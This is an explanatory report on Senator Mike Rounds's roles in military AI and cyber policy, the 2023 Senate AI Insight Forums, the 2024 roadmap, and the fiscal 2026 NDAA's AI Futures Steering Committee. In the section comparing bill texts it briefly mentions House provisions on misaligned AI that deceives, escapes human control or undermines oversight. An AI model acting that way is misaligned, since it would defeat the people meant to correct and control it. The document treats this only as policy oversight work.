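# Senator Mike Rounds on military AI, cyber policy and the Senate AI roadmap

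## Mike Rounds' Senate posts and the powers they carry

Mike Rounds, a Republican, has represented South Dakota in the United States Senate since January 2015. He matters for military AI because he chairs the Armed Services subcommittee that oversees the military's cyber forces and co-chairs the Senate AI Caucus, an informal bipartisan group. No other senator leads both. He was also one of the four senators who ran the AI Insight Forums of 2023 and published the Senate's AI roadmap in May 2024.

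Rounds's background is in business and state politics, not technology. He was a partner in an insurance and real estate firm, served in the state senate for a decade and was governor of South Dakota from 2003 to 2011. His interest in AI grew partly out of Armed Services work on detecting cyberattacks, according to The Hill (2023). His Senate posts carry very different amounts of power, which affects how much credit he can claim for any law.

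### The Cybersecurity Subcommittee

The Senate Armed Services Committee writes the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending but does not provide the money. The committee divides its work among seven subcommittees. John McCain, the Arizona Republican who then chaired the committee, added the cybersecurity subcommittee in January 2017, partly to strengthen the committee's oversight of government cybersecurity after Russia's hacks during the 2016 election, according to Nextgov's *Rounds to Lead Senate Armed Services Cyber Panel* (2017). McCain made Rounds, then two years into his first term, its chairman.

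Rounds has been the top Republican on the Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee ever since. The party with the Senate majority chairs every committee and subcommittee, and the senior member from the other party is called the ranking member. *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 119th Congress*, published by his office, lists his post in each two-year Congress. He was chairman whenever Republicans held the majority and ranking member whenever they did not.

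| Congress | Years | Senate majority | Rounds' post | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th | 2017–2018 | Republican | Chairman | Bill Nelson |
| 116th | 2019–2020 | Republican | Chairman | Joe Manchin |
| 117th | 2021–2022 | Democratic | Ranking member | Joe Manchin |
| 118th | 2023–2024 | Democratic | Ranking member | Joe Manchin |
| 119th | 2025–2026 | Republican | Chairman | Jacky Rosen |

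The Senate Armed Services Committee defined the subcommittee's remit as "policies and programs related to cyber forces, operations, and capabilities" in *Reed, Wicker Announce SASC Subcommittee Assignments for 118th Congress*. That covers Cyber Command, the US military command that defends military networks and carries out cyber operations. Science and technology went to the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, and information technology outside cyber went to a third subcommittee. By that division, software that hunts for intruders on a military network belongs to Rounds' subcommittee, while a research program on autonomous drones fits better with Emerging Threats. When he writes about AI in general, he is often outside his jurisdiction and needs the agreement of colleagues whose subcommittees cover the subject.

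A subcommittee chairman has two main powers. The first is calling hearings, which means choosing the subject, inviting the witnesses and presiding. Rounds did this on May 23, 2017, when the new subcommittee took testimony on the cyber posture of the armed services. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Cyber Posture of the Services* (2017) lists five of the subcommittee's nine members as present. A hearing puts officials on the record but cannot by itself make them act.

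The chairman's second power is over the text of the NDAA. When the committee drafts the bill, he and his staff assemble the cyber portion, so they have a large say in which proposals it includes from the start and which ones supporters must try to add later. A ranking member has staff, questions witnesses and negotiates over the same text, but cannot call hearings or control the first draft.

The full committee sits above both and has 27 members, according to Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025). It can rewrite anything the subcommittee sends up, and it handles nominations itself. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the full committee's chairman, presided when Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, the nominee to lead Cyber Command, testified in January 2026, according to the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing to Consider Nominations* (2026).

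### The Senate AI Caucus

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded the Senate AI Caucus in March 2019. One of its main aims was to connect senators and their staff with AI experts from companies, universities and the executive branch, as MeriTalk reported in *Senators Launch Bipartisan AI Caucus*. In *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman* (2023), Portman recalled that he and Heinrich saw a need for expertise within the Senate. Portman left the Senate in January 2023, and Rounds succeeded him as Republican co-chair alongside Heinrich.

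Rounds' office, on its *Caucus Membership* page, calls caucuses "informal groups" through which members with shared interests work together. A caucus has no power to write or block bills, vote on legislation or compel witnesses to appear. A co-chair can arrange a briefing, find a cosponsor from the other party and make a proposal look bipartisan before it reaches a committee.

That is worth something, but it is hard to measure. In *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, Senator Martin Heinrich's office credits the group with 15 bills that have become law since 2019. Congress passed those bills by its ordinary routes, so we can't tell from the count how many would have failed without the caucus. The count is also little evidence of Rounds' own influence, because all the examples that Heinrich's office describes became law in the Congress of 2019–2020, while Portman was co-chair. One of them, the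 AI for the Armed Forces Act, turned recommendations on military AI training into law as two sections of an NDAA.

The caucus probably helps Rounds most where its membership overlaps with his subcommittee's. Rosen, his Democratic counterpart on the subcommittee, belongs to both, as do Joni Ernst of Iowa and Gary Peters of Michigan. Ideas that Rounds raises in the informal caucus can reach senators who will later vote on the legislative text.

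### The Intelligence Committee

Rounds has sat on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence since 2023. In *Rounds Announces Committee Memberships for 119th Congress*, his office described his first two years there as a chance to learn how the intelligence agencies operate. He can question officials in closed session and vote on the committee's bills, but he does not set its agenda because he is not the chairman.

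Rounds' Intelligence Committee seat is closely related to his cyber work. One officer leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and Rudd was nominated for the two jobs together. Armed Services oversees the military command, and the Intelligence Committee oversees the agency's spying. Rounds sits on both committees, while most senators sit on one or neither. Much of what he learns and asks on the Intelligence Committee is classified, so his public record is bound to be incomplete.

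### How a provision gets into the NDAA

Most bills that a senator introduces never become law on their own, but Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades. Senators therefore try to add their proposals to it, and almost everything Rounds has achieved in law on military AI and cyber policy has come through the NDAA.

A provision may start as a bill that the senator has already introduced, such as Rounds' 2025 bill on artificial general intelligence, or as a few paragraphs that his staff give the committee. If the subject falls to the Cybersecurity Subcommittee, the text can enter the draft there. The full committee then debates the whole bill, amends it and votes to send it to the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee does the same with its own version. It finished the fiscal 2027 version on June 4, 2026, after debates that *Fiscal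 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (Roll Call, 2026) described as politically charged, including one on the Iran war.

The bill then goes to the Senate floor, where any senator may file an amendment, but few amendments get a separate vote. The bill's managers usually combine the uncontroversial ones into a single package for the Senate to pass. Ending debate takes 60 of 100 votes, so in practice neither party can pass its preferred version alone.

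At this stage each chamber has its own bill, which for fiscal 2027 were S. 4784 in the Senate and H.R. 8800 in the House. The leaders of the two Armed Services committees have to settle on a single text, and in most recent years they have done so in private talks without a formal conference committee. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the four leaders: Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate committee, and their House counterparts, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. Rounds is not one of them, and a provision he wrote can survive the talks intact, be reduced to a request for a report, or be dropped. Both chambers then vote on the agreed text, and the president signs it.

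The caucus's history shows how long this can take. Heinrich filed his Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as an amendment to the fiscal 2020 NDAA, with Portman and Brian Schatz of Hawaii as cosponsors. It became law a year later, as part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA. *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, put the proposed investment at $2.2 billion over five years.

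After a defense bill is signed, the Department of Defense still has to carry it out. A typical provision tells the department to set up a body, write a strategy or report to Congress by a deadline. Departments miss these deadlines, so a provision is good evidence of what Congress wanted but weaker evidence of what the department did. Congress can respond by questioning officials in a hearing, writing a stricter provision the next year, or freezing part of an office's budget until the work is delivered. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

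### Authorizing money and appropriating it

The NDAA may authorize the department to spend a certain sum on a program, but the department cannot draw on the Treasury until Congress passes a separate appropriations law, which a different committee writes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft defense spending bill (2026), for example, opens by stating that its sums "are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury".

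Military pay for fiscal 2027 shows how the two fit together. The Senate's NDAA contained a 3.6% raise, and the Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $202.9 billion for pay and benefits, enough to fund it. New programs are less assured of funding because, if Congress fails to agree on spending, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly extends the previous year's funding and generally bars new starts. According to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under one, for the first time in its history. An AI program that the NDAA authorized for that year could therefore have been lawful but received no new money.

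Rounds joined the Appropriations Committee in January 2025, so he now sits on both an authorizing committee and the committee that writes spending bills. The new seat gives him limited power over military AI. He is not on the defense subcommittee, which drafts the bill that funds cyber forces and research, so he can't vote on that bill until it reaches the full committee. He does sit on the subcommittee for military construction and veterans, which matters to Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota.

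### The 2026 election and the change of majority

South Dakota re-elected Rounds to a third term on November 3, 2026. He won 60.5% of the vote, down from nearly 66% in 2020, against 39.5% for Brian Bengs, a retired Air Force officer who ran as an independent. President Trump had backed Rounds, as the Associated Press noted in *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota* (2026), and the Democratic nominee had withdrawn in August. Rounds' new term runs until January 2033.

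Democrats won control of the Senate the same night, with a net gain of four seats and a majority of at least 51 to 49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Rounds will therefore lose the chairmanship of the Cybersecurity Subcommittee to a Democrat when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Rosen is the obvious candidate, since Manchin moved from ranking member to chairman when the majority last changed this way, in 2021. Rounds would most likely become ranking member for a third time, but neither party had announced its subcommittee posts by early December.

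He would then lose the power to call hearings and the first chance to shape the cyber portion of the NDAA. He would keep considerable bargaining power, because a majority of 51 would need at least nine Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster of the bill. The filibuster looks safer than it did in November. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to change it, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*.

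Schumer's survival as leader may also help Rounds. As majority leader, Schumer will decide what reaches the floor, and he led the four-senator AI group in which Rounds served. Schatz, a member of the AI Caucus, will be the new majority whip, the party's chief vote counter. Rounds' position as caucus co-chair does not depend on which party controls the Senate. Neither did his work on the forums and the roadmap in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and he chaired no committee or subcommittee.

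## The 2023 AI Insight Forums, the 2024 roadmap and what came of them

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed the four-senator AI group in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a public issue. He brought in Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Rounds and Todd Young of Indiana. AI affects the work of many Senate committees, and Schumer thought ordinary hearings were not enough, so the group invited outside experts to speak to any senator who wanted to attend. It held three briefings in the summer of 2023 and nine AI Insight Forums that autumn, and published its roadmap on May 15, 2024.

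### How the forums worked

The forums ran from September 13 to December 6, 2023. The first session was general, and the other eight each had one subject: innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risk, and national security. The four senators moderated the sessions, which drew more than 150 experts from AI developers, chip makers, universities, unions and civil rights groups.

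The opening session drew the most attention because Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other heads of technology companies attended. Each guest had three minutes to speak, according to the Butler Eagle. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted more than 65 senators in the room, none of whom could ask questions. Reporters could watch only the start (NPR Illinois, 2023). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objected to the closed format (Communications Daily, *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum*, 2023).

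The forums were only partly secret. Guests talked to reporters afterwards, and their written statements are public, including those in *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office. But outsiders can't check what was said in the discussions, including what senators asked in the later forums, which allowed more back-and-forth.

Senators' attendance fell sharply after the opening forum. Miller lists two senators besides the hosts who attended any part of the eighth forum and five who attended the ninth. Senate staff could also attend and may have learned a good deal, but most senators missed the detailed sessions.

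### What Rounds told the first forum

Rounds led the opening session with Schumer. Fox News obtained his prepared remarks, which are the best record of what he said, though he may have departed from them. In them he called AI "one of the main tools of the modern warfighter" and said that the United States had to lead in it so that its forces would have every advantage. He was much less definite about regulation. He said that how and when to regulate, and what part Congress should play, was "a matter of debate", and he warned against simple solutions to complex problems.

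He also said that rapid progress in AI had led to calls for a national effort like the Manhattan Project, and asked whether that project would have happened if the United States had not let in Albert Einstein and other foreign scientists. He worried that convincing fake text, photos and video would weaken public trust.

### The national security forum

The last two forums took place on December 6, 2023. At the morning session on long-term risk, Schumer asked the 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe. Several refused to give a number. The afternoon session covered national security. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, said he would begin with innovation and competition with China, and Rounds, Young and Heinrich would then each moderate a part.

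The 21 guests included the heads of Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and Shield AI, which all sell technology to the military. Former officials also attended, including Michèle Flournoy, once the Pentagon's policy chief, and Rob Portman, Rounds' predecessor in the AI Caucus. Only two guests represented civil liberties groups, and only one represented a union. Miller judged this forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

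Much of the discussion was about how the Pentagon could buy software more easily, recruit technical staff and speed up their security clearances. Industry guests urged the government to make "big bets" on AI. Matthew Biggs, president of a union for professional and technical engineers, replied that billions of dollars of public money would need strict oversight. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued in a statement that security agencies had raced to adopt AI with hardly any enforceable safeguards for civil rights.

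*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) nevertheless listed more money for defense AI as a point of consensus. The four senators repeated the point in the roadmap's summary of the session but left out both objections, so the summary makes the participants seem more united than they were.

At the press conference afterwards, Rounds said the Department of Energy's laboratories, which work on nuclear weapons, had AI capabilities that could serve defense too, as reported in FedScoop's *With AI development, Schumer says U.S. needs to hold competitive edge*. He also said the group had "five or six" bills in mind, but he would not name them. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), he thought committees would be less willing to take up the ideas if the four senators claimed "pride of ownership" at the start.

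### What the roadmap asks for

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, has eight sections, one for each of the specialized forums. The group wrote it mainly for Senate committees, which were free to ignore it.

Its requests vary a lot in firmness. In some places the senators named a sum of money, asked colleagues to pass a particular bill or backed a law outright. In others they asked committees to "consider" or "explore" whether a law was necessary. The firm requests include:

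- at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI
- passage of the CREATE AI Act, which would set up a shared national computing resource for researchers
- money for the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body
- a comprehensive federal privacy law
- a review of gaps in the regulation of AI in finance, taken from S. 3050, a bill that the four had introduced themselves in 2023

Apart from the privacy law, these would mostly spend money or commission studies. The senators used weaker wording for nearly everything that would restrict AI companies. On liability, for example, they asked committees to consider "whether there is a need" for new standards. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorts the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. This grouping is helpful, but it puts the liability item under new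 legislation, which makes it look firmer than it is.

### Where the $32 billion came from

The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. The commission estimated that agencies spent about $1 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020, and it proposed doubling the yearly amount five times (Ambrose, 2024, *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*). On its schedule, spending would be $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026 on. The roadmap lists many programs to fund but not their costs, so readers can't tell what the full sum would buy.

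Actual spending was about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, and only $1.8 billion of that was for work with AI at its core. The senators were asking for roughly ten times the $3 billion. Because caps limited ordinary spending, they proposed emergency appropriations, which fall outside such caps. Some news reports, including *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024), gave $32 billion as a total over three years, but the roadmap's text gives it as a yearly figure. Schumer expected defense to need about the same amount in addition, according to Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024).

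Rounds defended the spending to Jalonick, saying that it could support cures for some cancers and that better weapons systems could help the country avoid a war. Axios (2024) reported that all four senators accepted that they would have to persuade their colleagues to spend so much in an election year.

### Defense, export controls and AGI

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group set no funding figure for defense. It supported funding for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, trustworthy software in autonomous weapons platforms, military supercomputing, and a network linking sensors and commanders across the services. It also wanted more work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats that AI could make worse. The senators encouraged committees to write legislation "bolstering the use of AI in U.S. cyber capabilities", a subject that falls under Rounds' subcommittee.

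The senators were more cautious about weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. They asked committees to assess whether to write parts of the Defense Department's existing policy on these weapons into law, or to require notice when the department develops or uses them.

The senators wanted the Commerce Department's export bureau to actively manage sensitive technologies. They asked committees to investigate whether the bureau needed new powers and whether security mechanisms could be built into advanced AI chips. Committees were also asked to determine "when, or if" powerful AI systems should come under export controls. The senators also proposed a test for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as it does nuclear weapons information.

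In the section on long-term risk, the senators urged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fail industry standards. They favored rules based on what a system can do over rules based on how much computing power went into it. They wanted committees to develop a framework for deciding which circumstances would justify mandatory testing before release, but did not ask for such a mandate themselves.

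They took the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that could match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. The senators noted that experts did not agree on a definition. They encouraged committees to settle on a better one, estimate how likely AGI was and how much harm it could do, and base policy on the results. They also wanted intelligence agencies to keep watching for adversaries' progress towards AGI. This was unusually serious treatment of AGI for a Senate document in May 2024, though it led to no rule.

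### The critics and the senators' reply

Most civil society groups disliked the roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected their responses in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and attended the second forum, objected to the year of closed meetings and thought the roadmap said too little about corporate accountability and basic rights. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic" that had diverted pressure for regulation into an industry-dominated process. Cody Venzke of the ACLU pointed out that the senators supported more AI for defense and intelligence but almost no binding safeguards on its use there.

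Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticized the roadmap from the other side. He liked its investment in skills but thought its proposals on export controls and secrecy rested on exaggerated fears of catastrophe.

The charge about industry's weight is partly right. About 60% of the guests at the first forum were public figures from well-known technology companies, and the ninth leaned heavily towards contractors. Over the first six forums, however, industry was the largest group but not a majority. Miller counted 44 guests from industry out of 108, against nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The charge that the forums stalled legislation is harder to judge, because nobody can know whether Congress would have passed AI rules in 2023 without them.

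The senators answered that committees should write the laws. Schumer said that anything the Senate achieved would "be done by the committees", according to FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap*. Rounds had said much the same in December. This fairly describes how the Senate works, and it explains why the roadmap contains no draft bills. But committees also decide spending, so it doesn't explain why the senators were specific about money and tentative about rules for companies. The reason is probably that the two Democrats and two Republicans could agree on the money but not on the rules.

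### What happened to the recommendations

Schumer wanted separate AI bills to move as they were ready, starting with elections, rather than a single large bill. The Senate Rules Committee approved three election bills on the day the roadmap came out, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, but none became law before the 2024 election. The table shows what is on record about the progress of six other recommendations.

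| Recommendation | Wording | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI | Firm | Congress passed no emergency AI funding in 2024 |
| Pass the CREATE AI Act | Firm | House committee approval, June 2026; reintroduced in the Senate, April 2026 |
| Fund the AI Safety Institute | Firm | House committee approved a bill to put its successor into law, June 2026 |
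| Address intimate deepfakes | Supports "consideration" | Take It Down Act became law, May 2025 |
| Limit AI's energy demand and costs | General encouragement | Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill, September 2026 |
| Define AGI and plan for it | Asks for study and a policy | Fiscal 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee |

Only the items on deepfakes and AGI had led to a law, and the roadmap deserves limited credit for the deepfake law. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, was the work of Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were not in the four-senator group. The senators had used firmer wording to ask for legislation on AI-made child sexual abuse material, but one House bill on it had not advanced past introduction by June 2026, according to Steptoe (2026).

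The CREATE AI Act is the clearest test of the roadmap's results, because the senators asked for the bill by name and Rounds was among its sponsors. It would establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which would give researchers and students computing power, data and software that few universities can afford. The National Science Foundation already ran a pilot in 2024, and the bill would make the resource permanent by law. Rounds, Young, Heinrich and Cory Booker of New Jersey reintroduced it on April 29, 2026. In *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), published by Senator Todd Young's office, Rounds said the bill would serve the aims of President Trump's AI Action Plan and help South Dakota's universities expand their research.

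The House Science Committee approved its version of the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. That month, AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI)* (2026) listed no action on the Senate bill, S. 4441, after its introduction. The bill has met little open opposition, so it is probably held up more by competition for floor time and money than by disagreement about the idea.

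The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the House Science Committee backed a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to give the center a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both parties wanted to protect households from the energy costs of data centers, but Senate Democrats blocked the House-passed bill because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). That same month, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick way to pass a law.

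### Rounds' part in the roadmap and his own civilian bills

Rounds and three other senators signed the report, which shows that he could accept the whole text and was ready to defend it in public, but not which recommendations he proposed or resisted, or what he gave up to get an agreement. The four acknowledged that they had sometimes disagreed, and Rounds' advice to forget about "pride of ownership" made it even harder to trace an idea to one of them.

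A few passages in the roadmap do match things Rounds had said separately. In February 2024 he suggested that the Senate Finance Committee look at using Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, to pay for AI innovation in health care, according to Politico Pro's *Sen Young aims for AI report by April* (2024). Three months later the roadmap called for committees to examine how those programs pay for care that uses AI. Its call to consider easier immigration for skilled scientists fits his remark about Einstein. It also mentions the loss of local news in small towns and rural areas, and the South Dakota NewsMedia Association thanked him for that in *South Dakota Stakeholders Respond to Rounds’ AI Roadmap*, published by his office. None of this proves that he wrote the passages, since Young and Heinrich also represent rural areas and could have had the same ideas.

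The bills Rounds sponsored are better evidence of his priorities than the roadmap. He introduced five AI bills in 2024. His Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would create a regulatory sandbox, in which banks and other financial firms could test AI products under a regulator's supervision without meeting every ordinary rule. This goes well beyond the roadmap, which asked only for a review of gaps in financial regulation and for legislation to ensure that firms use accurate data.

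With Heinrich, Rounds also launched the American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make American research ten times faster by 2030, partly through AI. The Homestake AI Act of July 2026 grew out of that project. Like the CREATE AI Act, it reflects the roadmap's strongest theme, public support for research. The sandbox bill, however, seeks to loosen rules, an aim the roadmap did not express.

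## The defense AI and cyber provisions he wrote or backed

Rounds has had more success with defense AI than with his civilian bills. Congress included his proposal for a Pentagon committee on AGI in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, though it changed the text considerably. He introduced a proposal the same day for Cyber Command to work with AI companies, which Congress seems to have dropped.

### The AGI bill and the law that followed

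Rounds introduced his artificial general intelligence (AGI) bill on July 31, 2025, without cosponsors, four months after a witness had discussed AGI at a hearing. *S. 2604* (2025) would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an AGI Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, would lead it. The second-in-command of each military service would also be a member.

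The committee would track technologies that might lead to AGI, estimate how close adversaries were to achieving it, and study its military uses. It would also write a strategy for adopting AGI and develop defenses against an enemy that had it. The bill defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" makes the definition broad, since a system might qualify before anyone had shown that it could do those tasks.

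John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, proposed a separate House plan for a Pentagon office to study advanced AI. His plan gave much more attention to China and to "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions. He proposed it in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), and it became section 235 of the defense bill that the House passed in September, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 3838* (2025).

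President Trump signed the final NDAA on December 18, 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) calls the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. It has the co-chairs Rounds proposed and almost the same members.

| | Rounds' S. 2604 | House section 235 | Section 1535 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | AGI Steering Committee | One office, chosen by the secretary | AI Futures Steering Committee |
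| Meaning of AGI | Defined | Used but not defined | Used but not defined |
| Risk | Ethical and policy guardrails | Misaligned AI, deception, loss of control | Risk mitigation, guardrails, human override |
| Money | New methods such as loans and purchase commitments | Advice on resources | Broad estimate of needs |
| Meetings | No set schedule | No set schedule | At least every three months |
| Reports to Congress | One, by January 31, 2027 | First within 90 days, then every 180 days | One, by January 31, 2027 |
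| End date | December 31, 2027 | Ten years after enactment | December 31, 2027 |

The committee's duties still include AGI, although its name no longer does. Its first duty is to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI, so the Pentagon can start planning without first deciding whether AGI has arrived. But without a definition, the committee has to choose its own, and Congress will find it harder to judge whether the report has covered the subject. The Senate roadmap called for a better definition of AGI in 2024, and Rounds offered one, but Congress left it out.

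The funding change makes the law less ambitious. Purchase commitments and loan guarantees could help companies build computing capacity before the military had a finished product to buy. The final text calls only for an estimate of the money, staff and infrastructure the department would need, and omits the bill's reference to public-private partnerships.

The law goes further on risk than the bill, in which Rounds had asked for guardrails without specifying what they should do. Under section 1535, they should prevent misuse and keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical". The committee must also assess whether people could override AI through technical or other controls, but the section does not require any military system to have an override.

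### Which chamber supplied the changes

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA bill 26 to 1 on July 9, according to its *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*, three weeks before Rounds introduced S. 2604, his separate bill for an AGI committee. *Rounds Secures National Defense Victories*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, already lists the AGI committee among the provisions he claimed in the NDAA bill. The separate bill put his name on the idea, which a section of the NDAA would not have done.

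The committee leaders again settled the final text without a conference committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), traces section 1535 to both section 1626 of the Senate's bill and Moolenaar's section 235. ARI says it helped shape both versions.

The House probably supplied the wider subject of "advanced" AI and some of the emphasis on risk, since both are much more prominent in Moolenaar's text than in S. 2604. Neither text mentions quarterly meetings or a human override, although Moolenaar did ask about AI abilities that could undermine human oversight. Those two additions must have come from the Senate's section 1626 or from the negotiations.

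Moolenaar got far less of what he wanted in section 1535 than Rounds did. He had wanted war games about AI crises, a study of how to detect and disrupt Chinese AI projects, and an evaluation of a possible secure, Pentagon-led project to develop advanced AI. None of these is in the section, which refers to "adversaries" and doesn't name China. Its list of technologies to watch follows Rounds' almost item by item, including neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modeled on the brain. The committee's structure and timetable also recognizably follow his.

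That still doesn't prove that Rounds wrote the provision, since congressional staff and outside groups often draft text that a senator then sponsors. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* also lists the policy on advanced AI and AGI among its provisions. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that Rounds took up the idea early, gave it a form that largely survived, and chaired the subcommittee best placed to get it into the Senate's draft.

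### Whether the Pentagon set up the committee

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had met the April 1 deadline or that the committee had held a meeting. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law doesn't require it to announce either step.

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues calculated that it might meet only three or four times before its report was due. They worried that its senior members would delegate the work to subordinates, who could write an adequate report but put off the difficult disagreements. But they also noted that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. They thought the 11 months between the report and the committee's end date could be useful if Congress presses the committee to put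 its findings into practice.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, did press the Pentagon publicly. In March 2026 he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Rounds may have inquired privately, as a subcommittee chairman easily can.

Hegseth may not prioritize the part of the law about risk. In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The head of the Pentagon's chief AI office sits on the steering committee. In November the department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the office's mission had not changed.

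An audit of related work gives a better reason for doubt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the oversight office had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. This finding is about a different body and can't settle whether the steering committee is working, but it shows that the Pentagon can make an office responsible for AI oversight and leave most of its posts empty. The steering committee depends on the same department for all its staff.

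### The Cyber Command plan

Rounds' other AI bill of July 31, 2025 was closer to his subcommittee's main work. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2606* (2025) would have required the head of Cyber Command to finish a plan for working with industry on AI for cyber operations by August 1, 2026. The aim was to use the best commercial AI in both cyber attack and defense.

The plan had to deal with practical obstacles. Cyber Command would say:

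- which kinds of contract it could use, and whether it needed new legal powers
- how many people at partner companies would need security clearances
- how tools would move from development into operations
- what infrastructure the work required and what it would cost
- whether to create a new center or use an existing organization

Under S. 2606, the commander would brief Congress by November 1, 2026, and then at least once a year until the end of 2030. The repeated briefings made the bill stricter than the AGI bill, which provided for a single report.

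Rounds' office also claimed credit for this plan in the Senate committee's fiscal 2026 bill, but it apparently did not become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers the law's cyber title section by section and lists no such plan. The nearest match is section 1542, which adds AI to a yearly review of the cyber budget that Cyber Command controls, including whether the spending fits the department's roadmap for using AI in cyber work. That would help Congress track the spending, but it doesn't require Cyber Command to work with companies.

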